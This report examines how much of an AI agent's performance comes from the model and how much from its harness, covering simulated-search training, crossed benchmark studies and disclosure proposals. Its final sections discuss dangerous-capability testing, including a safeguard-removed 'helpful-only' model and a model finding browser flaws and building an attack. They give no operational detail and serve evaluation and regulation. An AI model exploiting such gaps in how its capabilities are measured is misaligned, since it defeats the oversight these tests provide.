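Searching is an expensive part of this training. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, one attempt at a task often takes more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate about 10 million. Commercial search services also limit how many requests a customer can send per second, so adding computers eventually stops speeding up training.

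In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues get around this with DR-Anything, a program that builds both the tasks and a private search engine. It starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 "seeds", such as names, facts or user queries. Starting from each seed, a deep research agent gathers information from the collection and uses it to write a question and the criteria for grading the answer. The model being trained isn't given that information and has to search for it.

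Suppose the collection holds council reports and the seed is the name of a town. The agent might find an audit and a national grant, then write a question asking how much the town itself saved after paying for the chargers. DR-Anything then simulates the searches a model would likely try for this question, fetches the resulting pages from the live web once, and adds them to the local collection. This way, reasonable searches that don't lead to the audit can still return realistic pages. The distractors in BrowseComp-Plus serve a similar purpose.

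In Ai2's comparison, search fees were $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 in the simulation. The average wait for searches during one attempt was 186 seconds on the live web and 0.8 seconds in the simulation.

Ai2 built three of these environments, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature, and trained Qwen3.5-4B in them one after another. Unlike the first DR Tulu, this model learned only by reinforcement, with no example runs to imitate. It could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt in a context window of 128,000 tokens. Earlier open research agents had trained with windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some with as few as 10 tool calls.

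A model that practises on a simulated web might do badly on the real one. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested everything on the live web, and averaged the results over the three domains:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy on the live web |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% |
| Trained on the live web | 35.4% |
| Trained in simulation | 38.2% |

Training in simulation did no harm and may have worked slightly better. With the questions held constant, models trained on the expanded collection of web pages did better than models trained on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

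The harness that gives a model its best results may be a poor choice for training it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a better retriever raised every model's score. During training, however, a weaker retriever worked better because the model learned to search more persistently, and this carried over to the live web. Salesforce researchers had applied a similar principle in *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025). They gave their agents only a basic search tool, a page reader without clickable links and a limited code interpreter, arguing that tools which make information too easy to extract don't challenge the model enough.

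### A small model against much larger ones

The finished model, DR-Tulu2-4B, averaged 49.3 on ten research benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the untrained model, according to Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), a news summary of Ai2's release.

| Model | Parameters | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 4 billion | 30.8 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | 4 billion | 49.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, with a page summariser | 30 billion | 39.6 |
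| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | about 41 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | about 50 |

On these benchmarks, the training added 18.5 points, nearly as much as using a model a hundred times larger. But Qwen3.5-397B is a general model without Ai2's training, and it might well move far ahead again if it were trained the same way. Several of the benchmarks also cover the kinds of question that DR-Tulu2-4B was trained on. Chen and colleagues report gains outside those domains too, so the training improved more than the model's answers to questions about company filings.

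Among open research agents, it led on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was BrowseComp-Plus, where it scored 53.1 against 53.6, a difference of about four questions.

DR-Tulu2-4B is still far behind the best current systems. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, while single agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as DR-Tulu2-4B when it used Anthropic's basic search tools, and a better harness raised Opus 4.6's score. A 4-billion-parameter model may not gain as much from a better harness, since the smallest Claude model gained the least from a memory tool.

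### Training a model to manage its own memory

Nguyen and colleagues also made the model manage its own context. When its memory is nearly full, their harness only sends a warning instead of compacting the memory automatically. The model must then call a tool that replaces the stored material with text it writes itself, and any other tool call returns an error until it does.

The model practises this during training, and it gets a lower reward when a run fails because it threw away the audit's address. It can therefore learn what to keep without anyone rewriting its instructions.

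Long runs create a problem for this kind of training, however. Each attempt gets one reward at the end, and every step in the attempt shares it. A run of 100 steps therefore has ten times as much influence on the model as a run of 10. In the Salesforce experiments, long failed runs became more common as training went on, even though they earned penalties, and the model got into the habit of repeating tool calls. Nguyen and colleagues correct for length with this formula:

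*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / (std(*R*) × *T*ᵢ)

*A*ᵢ is the weight given to each step of attempt *i*, *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *R* is the set of rewards for all attempts at the same question, and *T*ᵢ is the number of steps. Suppose two of four attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so a failed attempt gets −1 before the division by *T*ᵢ. Each step then gets −0.1 if the attempt had 10 steps and −0.01 if it had 100, so failed attempts of either length have the same total influence.

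The training questions have to be hard as well. OpenAI's research agent answered less than 65% of Salesforce's short-answer questions correctly, and an agent running o4-mini needed up to 50 tool calls per question. The best Salesforce model, which has 20 billion parameters, scored 28.7% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. This small open model, running in a simple loop, reached about the same level as OpenAI's agent seven months after that agent's launch, though the two weren't tested on exactly the same questions.

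### Copying a harness into a model of the same size

DR Tulu and the Salesforce models learned to work inside a loop that stayed in place after training. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked whether training can make the harness unnecessary. They recorded what a model did inside a harness, trained a second model, the student, on the records, and then ran the student without the harness.

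Most of their experiments use tiny models with about 0.68 million parameters. In one task, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, closing each with a bracket of the same kind in the right order. For example, ([]) is valid but ([)] isn't. After each step, the harness estimates how likely the model is to finish with a valid string, and tends to undo steps that lower the chance.

The other task is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target in a small grid. Gai and colleagues also used A*, a classic search method, for this task. The harness keeps a queue of positions and always continues from the one with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves so far and *h* is an estimate of the moves remaining. The model only picks the two most promising moves from each position. This harness solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set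 with mostly longer solutions.

No student of the same size matched its harness. Students that learned only from the records did worse than the original model. Those that started as a copy of the original model and also trained on ordinary examples performed about as well as it did. Training for longer, or on twenty times as many records, made little difference.

Gai and colleagues argue that a model of the same size can learn a simpler harness. To test this, they used one that deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier spots a mistake, and lets the model try again. Their appendix gives these results:

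| | Bracket frequencies as in training | Frequencies reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Best student trained on the harness's records | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| Simple harness with a perfect verifier | 99.6% | 87.3% |

These figures support the claim only weakly. The original model already handled familiar strings so well that it had little left to learn. On unfamiliar strings, the harness added 22.3 points, but the best student model gained 3 points.

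Larger students did better, and the largest eventually beat the backtracking harness. No student matched A* search, but the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as student size increased.

Letting the student write out more of its reasoning also helped. Gai and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems that take 20 steps to solve, varying how many of the first steps the models wrote out before answering. Models that wrote out only a few steps did far worse alone than in a harness that checked every step, while those that wrote out 19 or 20 did as well alone as in the harness.

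### Competition maths

The last experiment, which is closer to real use, tests Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths problems with a harness that works a little like OpenRouter's Fusion. Several copies of the model solve a problem separately, and further calls combine their solutions in stages. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems in one attempt, and 43.6% in a harness that made 85 calls. The best student of the same size reached about 36%, so it kept roughly 40% of the harness's gain. Students did worst when they learned from the harnesses with the most stages.

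Moving to a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap. But the larger model was presumably better at maths to begin with, so this doesn't prove that it learned the harness's method. A fair test would compare its gain from this training with its gain from the same amount of ordinary maths training.

Gai and colleagues also tested the harness with QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained heavily on Olympiad proofs. The harness had no clear benefit with up to seven calls, and only a much larger harness produced a clear gain. This may mean that training had already taught QED-Nano whatever a small harness could add. But the test problems came from the model's training set, which probably left less room for improvement.

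### What the theorem says

Gai and colleagues also prove a theorem about deciding whether a path exists from point *s* to point *t* by following one-way arrows. There are *N* points, and some are connected by arrows. A table *A* lists the arrows, with *A*ᵤᵥ = 1 if one goes from *u* to *v*.

In the harness version, the model looks up only one table entry at a time. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached, uses the model to look up which arrows lead out of them, and adds the new points to the list. This always gives the right answer after at most *N*² lookups, and the harness needs memory proportional only to *N*. Tracing a claim from a newspaper to a press release to the original audit is a similar search.

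The student gets the whole table at once and has to answer by itself. It may first write up to about *c* × log₂(*n*) tokens of reasoning, where *n* is the input length and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1 and the input has a million symbols, the limit is about 20 tokens.

The proof has three steps:

- A transformer (the type of network behind these language models) with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input.
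- So little writing doesn't take the student out of this class. With an alphabet of two tokens, there are only about a million different texts of 20 tokens, and a circuit could check them all at the same time.
- Path-finding is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, and if so, path-finding is one of them.

If that belief is correct, no student of this kind can solve every path-finding problem, however well it is trained. The theorem doesn't establish how often the student fails. The student might do well on most of the graphs it is given in practice, because the theorem only rules out success on every possible graph, with inputs of unlimited length.

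More importantly for research agents, the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can write at length. DR-Tulu2-4B has a context window of 128,000 tokens and can make 150 tool calls, so it can keep its own list of places it has looked. This explains why training can help a small research agent so much even though Gai and colleagues' student models failed to match their harnesses. The trained agent still takes all the steps, but it has learned to choose them better. Training can therefore replace the instructions in a harness more easily than the work. For example, a model that has learned to compare two drafts still needs the tokens to write both.

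### Dependence on the harness used in training

A model may also come to rely on the format it was trained in. Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce found that QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 models worked better when the harness packed the question and all earlier tool results into one long message instead of a conversation. They suspect this is because these models were trained mainly on single-step tasks, such as maths problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b handled the normal conversation format well, so the team kept it for that model. Testing all these models in a single format would have made some of them look worse than they were.

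Testing a model in many harnesses can reveal this kind of dependence. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a test across eight harness configurations. DeepSeek trained the model with a standard recipe and mainly changed the data, by generating tasks and environments automatically on a large scale. Training in many environments plausibly makes a model less dependent on any one harness.

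If the model scored similarly in all eight configurations, developers could choose a harness without worrying much about the model. Similar scores would be weaker evidence about the effect of training, because a capable model might adapt to unfamiliar harnesses anyway. The most informative test would compare the model's scores in the same eight configurations before and after its agent training. If the scores became more alike, training probably reduced the model's dependence on the harness. It would also matter whether the eight included harnesses the model had never practised in.

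### How the line between model and system moves

Training can move a function from the harness into the model. Planning, for example, moved from developers' scripts into OpenAI's specially trained o3, and then into the ordinary models that OpenAI now recommends for multi-step research. A "plain model with tools" from 2026 may therefore include planning learned in training, as well as the harness functions that its maker sells as settings.

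Harnesses can also speed up this process by producing training data. A good harness helps a model complete tasks that it would fail alone, and its maker can train the next model on the successful runs, as the LongCat team did. The next model then needs less help, so the same harness would look less valuable in a new test. This could partly explain why Perplexity's lead on DRACO halved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although neither company has published evidence of such training.

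Some parts of a harness can't move into the model this way. Training can teach a model to look for the council's audit, but if the council publishes it after the training ends, the model still needs a search engine that has indexed it and a tool that can open it. The model also needs to be given access to paywalled company filings and a customer's private files. As models get better at planning and managing searches, access to documents like these should account for more of what a research product adds.

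## How to divide the credit between model and harness

A test that swaps only the harness shows what the harness adds to one model, but the same harness may add more or less to another model. To measure this variation, researchers use a crossed design, in which they run several models in several harnesses and score every combination on the same tasks. The model effect is the difference between models' scores averaged over all the harnesses, and the harness effect is the difference between harnesses' scores averaged over all the models. The interaction is how much the harness effect changes from one model to another.

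Suppose two models score 40 and 50 in a simple loop, and 60 and 70 in a research product. The product adds 20 points to both, so there is no interaction between the model and the product. If the second model scored only 60 in the product, the product would add 20 points to the first model's score and 10 to the second's, so its contribution would depend on the model.

### DRACO as a two-by-two table

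*DRACO* includes the smallest possible crossed design, with two versions of Opus, each tested alone and in Perplexity's product. Between the worst combination (plain Opus 4.5, at 46.7) and the best (the product with Opus 4.6, at 70.5), the score rises by 23.8 points. A developer could make the two changes in either order:

| Order of changes | Gain from the newer model | Gain from the product |
|---|---|---|
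| Model first, then product | 59.8 − 46.7 = 13.1 | 70.5 − 59.8 = 10.7 |
| Product first, then model | 70.5 − 67.2 = 3.3 | 67.2 − 46.7 = 20.5 |
| Average | 8.2 | 15.6 |

Averaging over the possible orders is called the Shapley method, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a group's winnings among its members. It gives 8.2 of the 23.8 points to the model and the other 15.6 to the product.

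The separate gains from the two changes, 13.1 and 20.5 points, sum to 33.6. The actual gain from making both changes is 9.8 points smaller, and this shortfall is the interaction. The Shapley method subtracts half of the shortfall from each separate gain. This equal split is a convention for sharing an overlap fairly, and the data don't show that half of the overlap belongs to the model and half to the product.

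The product also had less room to improve a better model, but this explains only part of the interaction, because the product recovered 38% of the points that plain Opus 4.5 had missed but only 27% of those that plain Opus 4.6 had missed.

The same calculation gives a different division under each of the three judges:

| Judge | Total gain | Newer model | Product | Product's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
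| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.8 | 8.2 | 15.6 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.8 | (11.4 + 5.2) / 2 = 8.3 | (5.4 + 11.6) / 2 = 8.5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.5 | (10.8 + 7.1) / 2 = 8.95 | (7.7 + 11.4) / 2 = 9.55 | 52% |

The newer model adds almost the same number of points under all three judges. The number of points the product adds varies more, so its share of the credit is two-thirds by Gemini's scores and about half by the other two judges' scores.

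The division of credit also depends on which model versions are compared. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and 4.6 only months apart, which left little time for the model to improve. If the comparison had started from a much older model that scored 20 alone and 40 in the product, the total gain would have been 50.5 points, with about 35 credited to the model and about 15 to the product. The product's share would have fallen from 66% to 30%, even though the product was the same.

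Regardless of the versions, the product's share also includes any points that plain Claude lost because of its prompt and tools. "Two-thirds of the gain came from the harness" therefore correctly summarizes one judge's scores for two models, but it doesn't apply to other models.

### Larger crossed studies

Researchers who test only two models can't tell a trend from a peculiarity of one of them. Starace's GAIA test had 15 combinations of model and harness. He publicly registered his predictions before running it, so he couldn't choose them to fit the results.

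He predicted that the choice of harness would change at least one model's score by 10 points on the easier questions, and it changed Haiku 4.5's by more than 20. The largest difference in the study was Opus 4.7's 28-point gain on the harder questions, a figure that excludes runs spoiled by a software fault.

Another prediction was that the strongest models would depend less on the harness. With the spoiled runs excluded, this held for Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the choice of harness mattered about as much for the strongest model as for the weakest. The harness with a planner, an actor and a rater helped all three Claude models on the harder questions, but its small gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.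 Starace switched reasoning off for every model, so the gaps might be different in normal use.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 configurations on three benchmarks of work done through a command line. They crossed five models with four harnesses, and also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. On Terminal-Bench 4, which has the hardest tasks, the ranking of the two leading models reversed. The table shows how many of 63 tasks each solved:

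| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands and trails it by 19 in Pi, a minimal harness with four tools. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so chance plays some part in this 24-task swing. But even if every task were a coin flip, chance would typically produce a swing of only about 8 tasks. Pi almost certainly suits GPT better than Claude. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is much less certain, so there is stronger evidence that the harness changes the gap between the models than that it changes which one leads.

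Models didn't always score highest in their own maker's harness. Claude did so in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT never did in Codex. Spending more didn't guarantee a better result either. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT solved five more tasks in Pi than in DeepSeek's harness, though it cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's.

Smaller models can depend on the harness even more. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) ran four small open models in five coding harnesses on 413 software issues. Nvidia's Nemotron solved 14 issues in Codex and 89 in mini-SWE-agent, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 66 in Codex and 2 in mini-SWE-agent. Ranking these two harnesses by one model's results would give the wrong order for the other model.

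Not every study finds large effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared seven models in three harnesses, and each harness came first with two of the models. On average across models, no two harnesses clearly differed, and the differences were within 2 points on the larger set of tasks. Eight of the twelve differences for individual models were within 5 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three models. The same harness came first with every model, but its lead over a harness called nanobot was 10.3 points with one model and only 2.1 with another.

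### Why the estimated shares disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, with two runs of each combination:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
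|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) averaged 18.5 across harnesses for a given model and 2.4 across models for a given harness. Zhang and colleagues report the ratio, 7.8, as evidence that harnesses can matter far more than models.

The total variance in a crossed study can be split into a model part, a harness part and an interaction. Applying this split to the published scores of four studies gives very different answers:

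| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, coding | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Zarzycki, coding | 33% | 15% | 53% |
| Starace, harder GAIA questions | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| The same, with only Claude and GPT | 42% | 13% | 46% |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Li and colleagues, ALE-CLI (professional work) | 33% | 36% | 31% |

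The figures cover only the harnesses that ran every model, and Starace's figures count spoiled runs as wrong. Some of each interaction is due to chance, because a model and harness that happened to have a good run together look like a good fit. Chance could account for much of the interaction on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI.

The harness explains 88% of the variance in a study by Zhang and colleagues, while the model explains 88% in one by Li and colleagues. Most of this contradiction comes from what the researchers chose to test. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were nearly tied on a leaderboard, then built harnesses ranging from a deliberately bare one to one with self-checks and error recovery. Li and colleagues tested four existing harnesses with five models, two of which did very badly on Terminal-Bench 4. If only Claude and GPT are included, the model's share in their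 study falls from 88% to 42%, and the interaction between model and harness becomes the largest part.

Zhang and colleagues say that their ratio isn't universal, and that a test of comparable models in which model variance was larger than harness variance would be evidence against their claim. TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI come closest to such a test, with the five models' averages within 9 points of each other. On both, the average variance across harnesses is about equal to the average variance across models. This supports the weaker claim that the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice between good models.

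Their evidence for ranking reversals is also weak. They count six reversals among nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one extra task solved in 200 attempts.

### Causes of an interaction

When a harness suits a model, the causes in the recorded runs are mostly simpler than a shared way of working.

OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. Li and colleagues report that this check ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with a required field missing. Kimi did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

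Pi puts no time limit on commands. On one task, Kimi ran a script in the image editor GIMP that left the program waiting for input until the 40-minute deadline. When Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error. Kimi then found the bug and completed the task. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in Pi, so it had less need for the harness to set them. Kimi never received an error in Pi that it could respond to, so a developer who scored only the final results might wrongly conclude that it can't recover from errors.

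Zarzycki found a similar fault in Codex, which instructed the models to edit files with a particular tool even when the harness didn't offer it. After the first refusal, gpt-oss-20b tried to call the missing tool again in 91.5% of runs. Qwen did so in only 7.7% and was quicker to switch to another way of editing. Since OpenAI makes both Codex and gpt-oss, gpt-oss-20b may have learned to expect the tool in training.

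Developers could fix several of these faults with a few lines of code, so some of the interaction between model and harness in these studies may disappear once they do. Anthropic similarly recovered lost points on DRACO by changing how it collected Claude's reports.

### Similar totals from different successes

Two harnesses can get nearly the same score while solving different sets of issues. With the same Qwen model, DeepSeek's harness solved 100 of 411 issues and SWE-agent solved 101, but only 63 were the same, so together they solved 138. On 59 of the 75 issues that only one harness solved, the model had tried to edit files in both, so most of the differences arose after it had started work. All 20 combinations of model and harness together solved 199 issues, while the best single combination solved 102.

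Part of the gain from using two harnesses would also come from running one harness twice, because a model rarely solves exactly the same problems each time. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best of four attempts scored well above the average attempt in several combinations of model and harness. To measure what a second harness adds, a study would need to compare one run in each harness with two runs in the same harness. If the two harnesses still solved more problems, a developer could benefit from merging their reports, even with a single model.

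### Proposals for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue that readers can learn little about a model from its score on a long task unless they know the harness. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Moving Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

One proposal is that every published result come with a "Harness Card". It would describe where the agent runs and its step limits, which tools it has, how it handles context, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks its work, and which actions need permission. To compare models, researchers would either use the same harness for every model or vary the harness deliberately and report how model and harness interact. The smallest acceptable test would have two models and two harnesses.

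Zhang and colleagues accept that agreeing on one standard harness, as objectors often propose, would give a valid ranking, but only for that harness. The choice of standard would also affect which model ranked higher. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude is ahead on Terminal-Bench 4 with OpenHands, while GPT is far ahead with Pi.

At least one later benchmark, *kw-bench* (2026), cites the proposal and follows it by listing the version and settings of each of the four harnesses it tested. This disclosure is more useful because the benchmark's author built one of the harnesses.

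A card would have immediately exposed the weaknesses of DRACO's baseline. Perplexity might be less willing to fill out a card for its own product, since its search ranking and standing instructions are probably trade secrets. A crossed test requires less disclosure. Perplexity swapped one Opus model for another inside its product and published the scores without revealing how the product works.

Even a complete card only lists the differences between two systems. Someone still has to change them one at a time to learn which ones affected the score.

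### Three views of where the ability lies

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the gain from a harness. On one view, the harness reveals ability that the model already has. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes harness design as a step toward "unlocking raw LLMs' capabilities". In its data-science tasks, agents often judged a statistical model by its accuracy on the data used to train it, a basic mistake. The language model could test on separate data but didn't do so reliably until the harness required it. In coding tasks, agents sometimes submitted an empty answer because they had done two steps in the wrong order, and one added check raised the pass rate by over 2%. If this view is right, a plain model's score is a lower limit on what it can do.

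Others hold that ability belongs only to the whole system. Guo and colleagues argue that performance is "a property of the model-harness pairing". One reason, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that a model receives only the text that the harness puts in its context and retains nothing between calls unless the harness supplies it. On this view, asking how good Opus 4.6 is at research would be like asking how fast an engine is without saying which car it is in. Zhang and colleagues still think researchers can compare models if they control the harness.

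The third view is that the harness is a temporary aid that better models will make unnecessary. Starace's prediction drew on a version of this view, that "elicitation matters less when the model is more capable". Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Zhang and colleagues reject the view, partly because Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved.

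Some results from small models do fit the third view. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that small models lack the know-how to carry out a task reliably, such as checking that a file exists before reporting the task finished, and that larger models do this without help from the harness. With a model of about 2 billion parameters, their harness scored 0.821 out of 1 and the best rival scored 0.271. The scores were 0.876 and 0.801 at 4 billion parameters, and 0.941 and 0.896 at 35 billion. Wang and Huang caution that they tested only one model of each size, from different families, so the trend may not be due to size. They also developed the harness alongside the test.

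### Evidence that would separate the views

To test the first view, researchers could take questions that a model answers only inside a research product and give the plain model many attempts at them, with the same total budget. If it answered most of them, the product would mainly have made existing ability more reliable. If it kept failing, they could give it the documents that the product had found. GPT-4.1 answered most BrowseComp-Plus questions once it had the right documents, so it could already read and combine them. But the documents were never in the model, so "revealing ability" poorly describes what a better search engine does.

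Researchers could test the second view by first repairing the obvious faults in each harness, then putting equal effort into adapting each harness to each model. If rankings still reversed over repeated runs, ability would depend on the pairing. If each model scored about the same in every well-adapted harness, it would make sense to speak of the model's own ability.

Early results suggest that harness improvements carry over only partly to other models. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found this for harnesses that models had improved automatically. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness tuned around LongCat-2.0 also helped a different model on similar tasks, but the gains didn't extend to unrelated kinds of task. A harness tuned for market reports may therefore transfer better to a new model than to legal questions.

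Testing the third view would take a longer experiment, with one unchanged harness and several generations of the same model family. The tasks would have to get harder as the models improve, because a harness can look unnecessary when a new model finds the old tasks easy. Starace's results suggest that this happens, since the choice of harness barely affected Opus on easier questions but mattered a great deal on harder ones. DRACO's shrinking gap comes from two models on one fixed set of tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the harness is becoming unnecessary or the tasks are becoming too easy.

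The plain baseline would have to stay unchanged too. If its maker added compaction or subagents partway through, the research product's lead over it would shrink even though the model still needed those functions.

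## Models and systems in safety testing and in law

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. These tests need a harness too, and the developer can use only the harnesses that exist at the time. Other companies may later build better harnesses around the same model, which can make it more dangerous without retraining.

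### An invented example

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes at least 50% of a set of simulated network attacks. Its new model completes 38% when run in the developer's simple loop. A better harness added 8 points to the previous model's score, so the developer adds 8 points to the new model's score as a safety margin. The result, 46%, is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

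Six months later, another company releases a harness with subagents and a memory tool, in which the model completes 57% of the attacks. This harness adds 19 points because it suits the new model unusually well. The developer wrongly assumed that a harness raises every model's score by about the same amount. Studies that test several models in each of several harnesses contradict this.

A harness can also raise a score just by giving the model more attempts. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a task, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One success is enough for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked.

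How testers count attempts can therefore determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Irregular, a security lab that gave the model ten multi-stage attack challenges. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If the threshold were 75%, Astra would cross it based on the share of challenges solved at least once (90%), but not based on its average success rate.

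### Elicitation and safety margins

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published guidelines for elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability) as part of an example testing protocol. As a compromise between safety and cost, the guidelines set a level of elicitation that METR hoped a small, experienced team could reach within a month. METR also published a short report on research that could help developers set a safety margin for later improvements to an agent.

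Later results show why it is hard to choose a single margin. Changing the harness settings moved Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score by 38 points, while compaction made practically no difference to Opus 4.8's score on DRACO. A margin large enough for the first case would put many harmless models over a threshold, and a margin based on the second would be almost useless.

Elicitation has to account for refusals as well as the harness. Models often refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal is scored as a wrong answer. On one set of biology questions, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%. The true figure is probably in between, so OpenAI reports both and treats the higher one as a cautious upper limit.

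Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the safeguards removed, to avoid most refusals. In its biological tests of Opus 5, Anthropic ran several versions saved during training and reported the highest score on each test. Developers could likewise test a model in several harnesses and report the best result.

### Harnesses in current system cards

OpenAI describes its risk results for Astra as a lower bound, because longer runs or a different harness could bring out more capability. For its most demanding security test, OpenAI ran Astra in its coding agent Codex, with web access, the ultra effort setting and up to 64 subagents. In 29 hours, longer than a one-day test would have allowed, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on a test version that lacked some of the browser's protections. It needed another 12 hours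 to adapt the attack to the official release.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its targets were different, so the harness may not explain this result. But OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, partly because a model at that level can attack hardened systems without human help. Irregular's results alone would have given much weaker support for that decision.

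Anthropic took a more standard approach with Opus 5 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into an attack. It used the benchmark's own harness rather than building one to improve the score. It raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours so that slow reasoning wouldn't end an attempt early. In a second set of runs, the harness prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped before using all 300 turns. This raised the average score from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16.

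A standard harness makes models easier to compare, but an attacker has no reason to use one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Opus 5 a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt in its own simulated attacks, and still thought a higher limit would probably improve the results.

A test can also miss a weakness that appears only in longer work. Opus 5 roughly matched the larger Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, but did much worse when Anthropic had each model run a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic cites this as part of its evidence that Opus 5 hasn't reached the higher of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

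That evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were only three runs and the two with Opus 5 used an early version. More importantly, a harness might fix this kind of fault, for example by limiting the time spent on checks. A developer should try to remove a weakness with a better harness before treating it as reassuring.

### The EU's definitions of a model and a system

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and can become part of many different systems.

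The Act doesn't define an AI agent. The European Commission advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, since agents usually have an interface. By that reasoning, Claude Opus is a model and Perplexity Deep Research is a system that contains it.

A plain model with tools is harder to classify because its maker's servers may supply much of the harness. The definitions alone don't make clear where the model ends and the system begins.

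The distinction matters because the Act regulates systems mainly by what people use them for, with the strictest rules for high-risk uses, while its rules on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, apply to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Harnesses in the EU's Code of Practice

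A developer can meet its duties for these models by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The text, republished as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models, not systems, but developers who sign it agree that a risk assessment should include the software around the model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee both.

The Code sets two minimum standards for model tests. Developers have to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and they have to test the model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with an equivalent harness and tools. Expected use includes products the developer is planning. It also includes products other companies have built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

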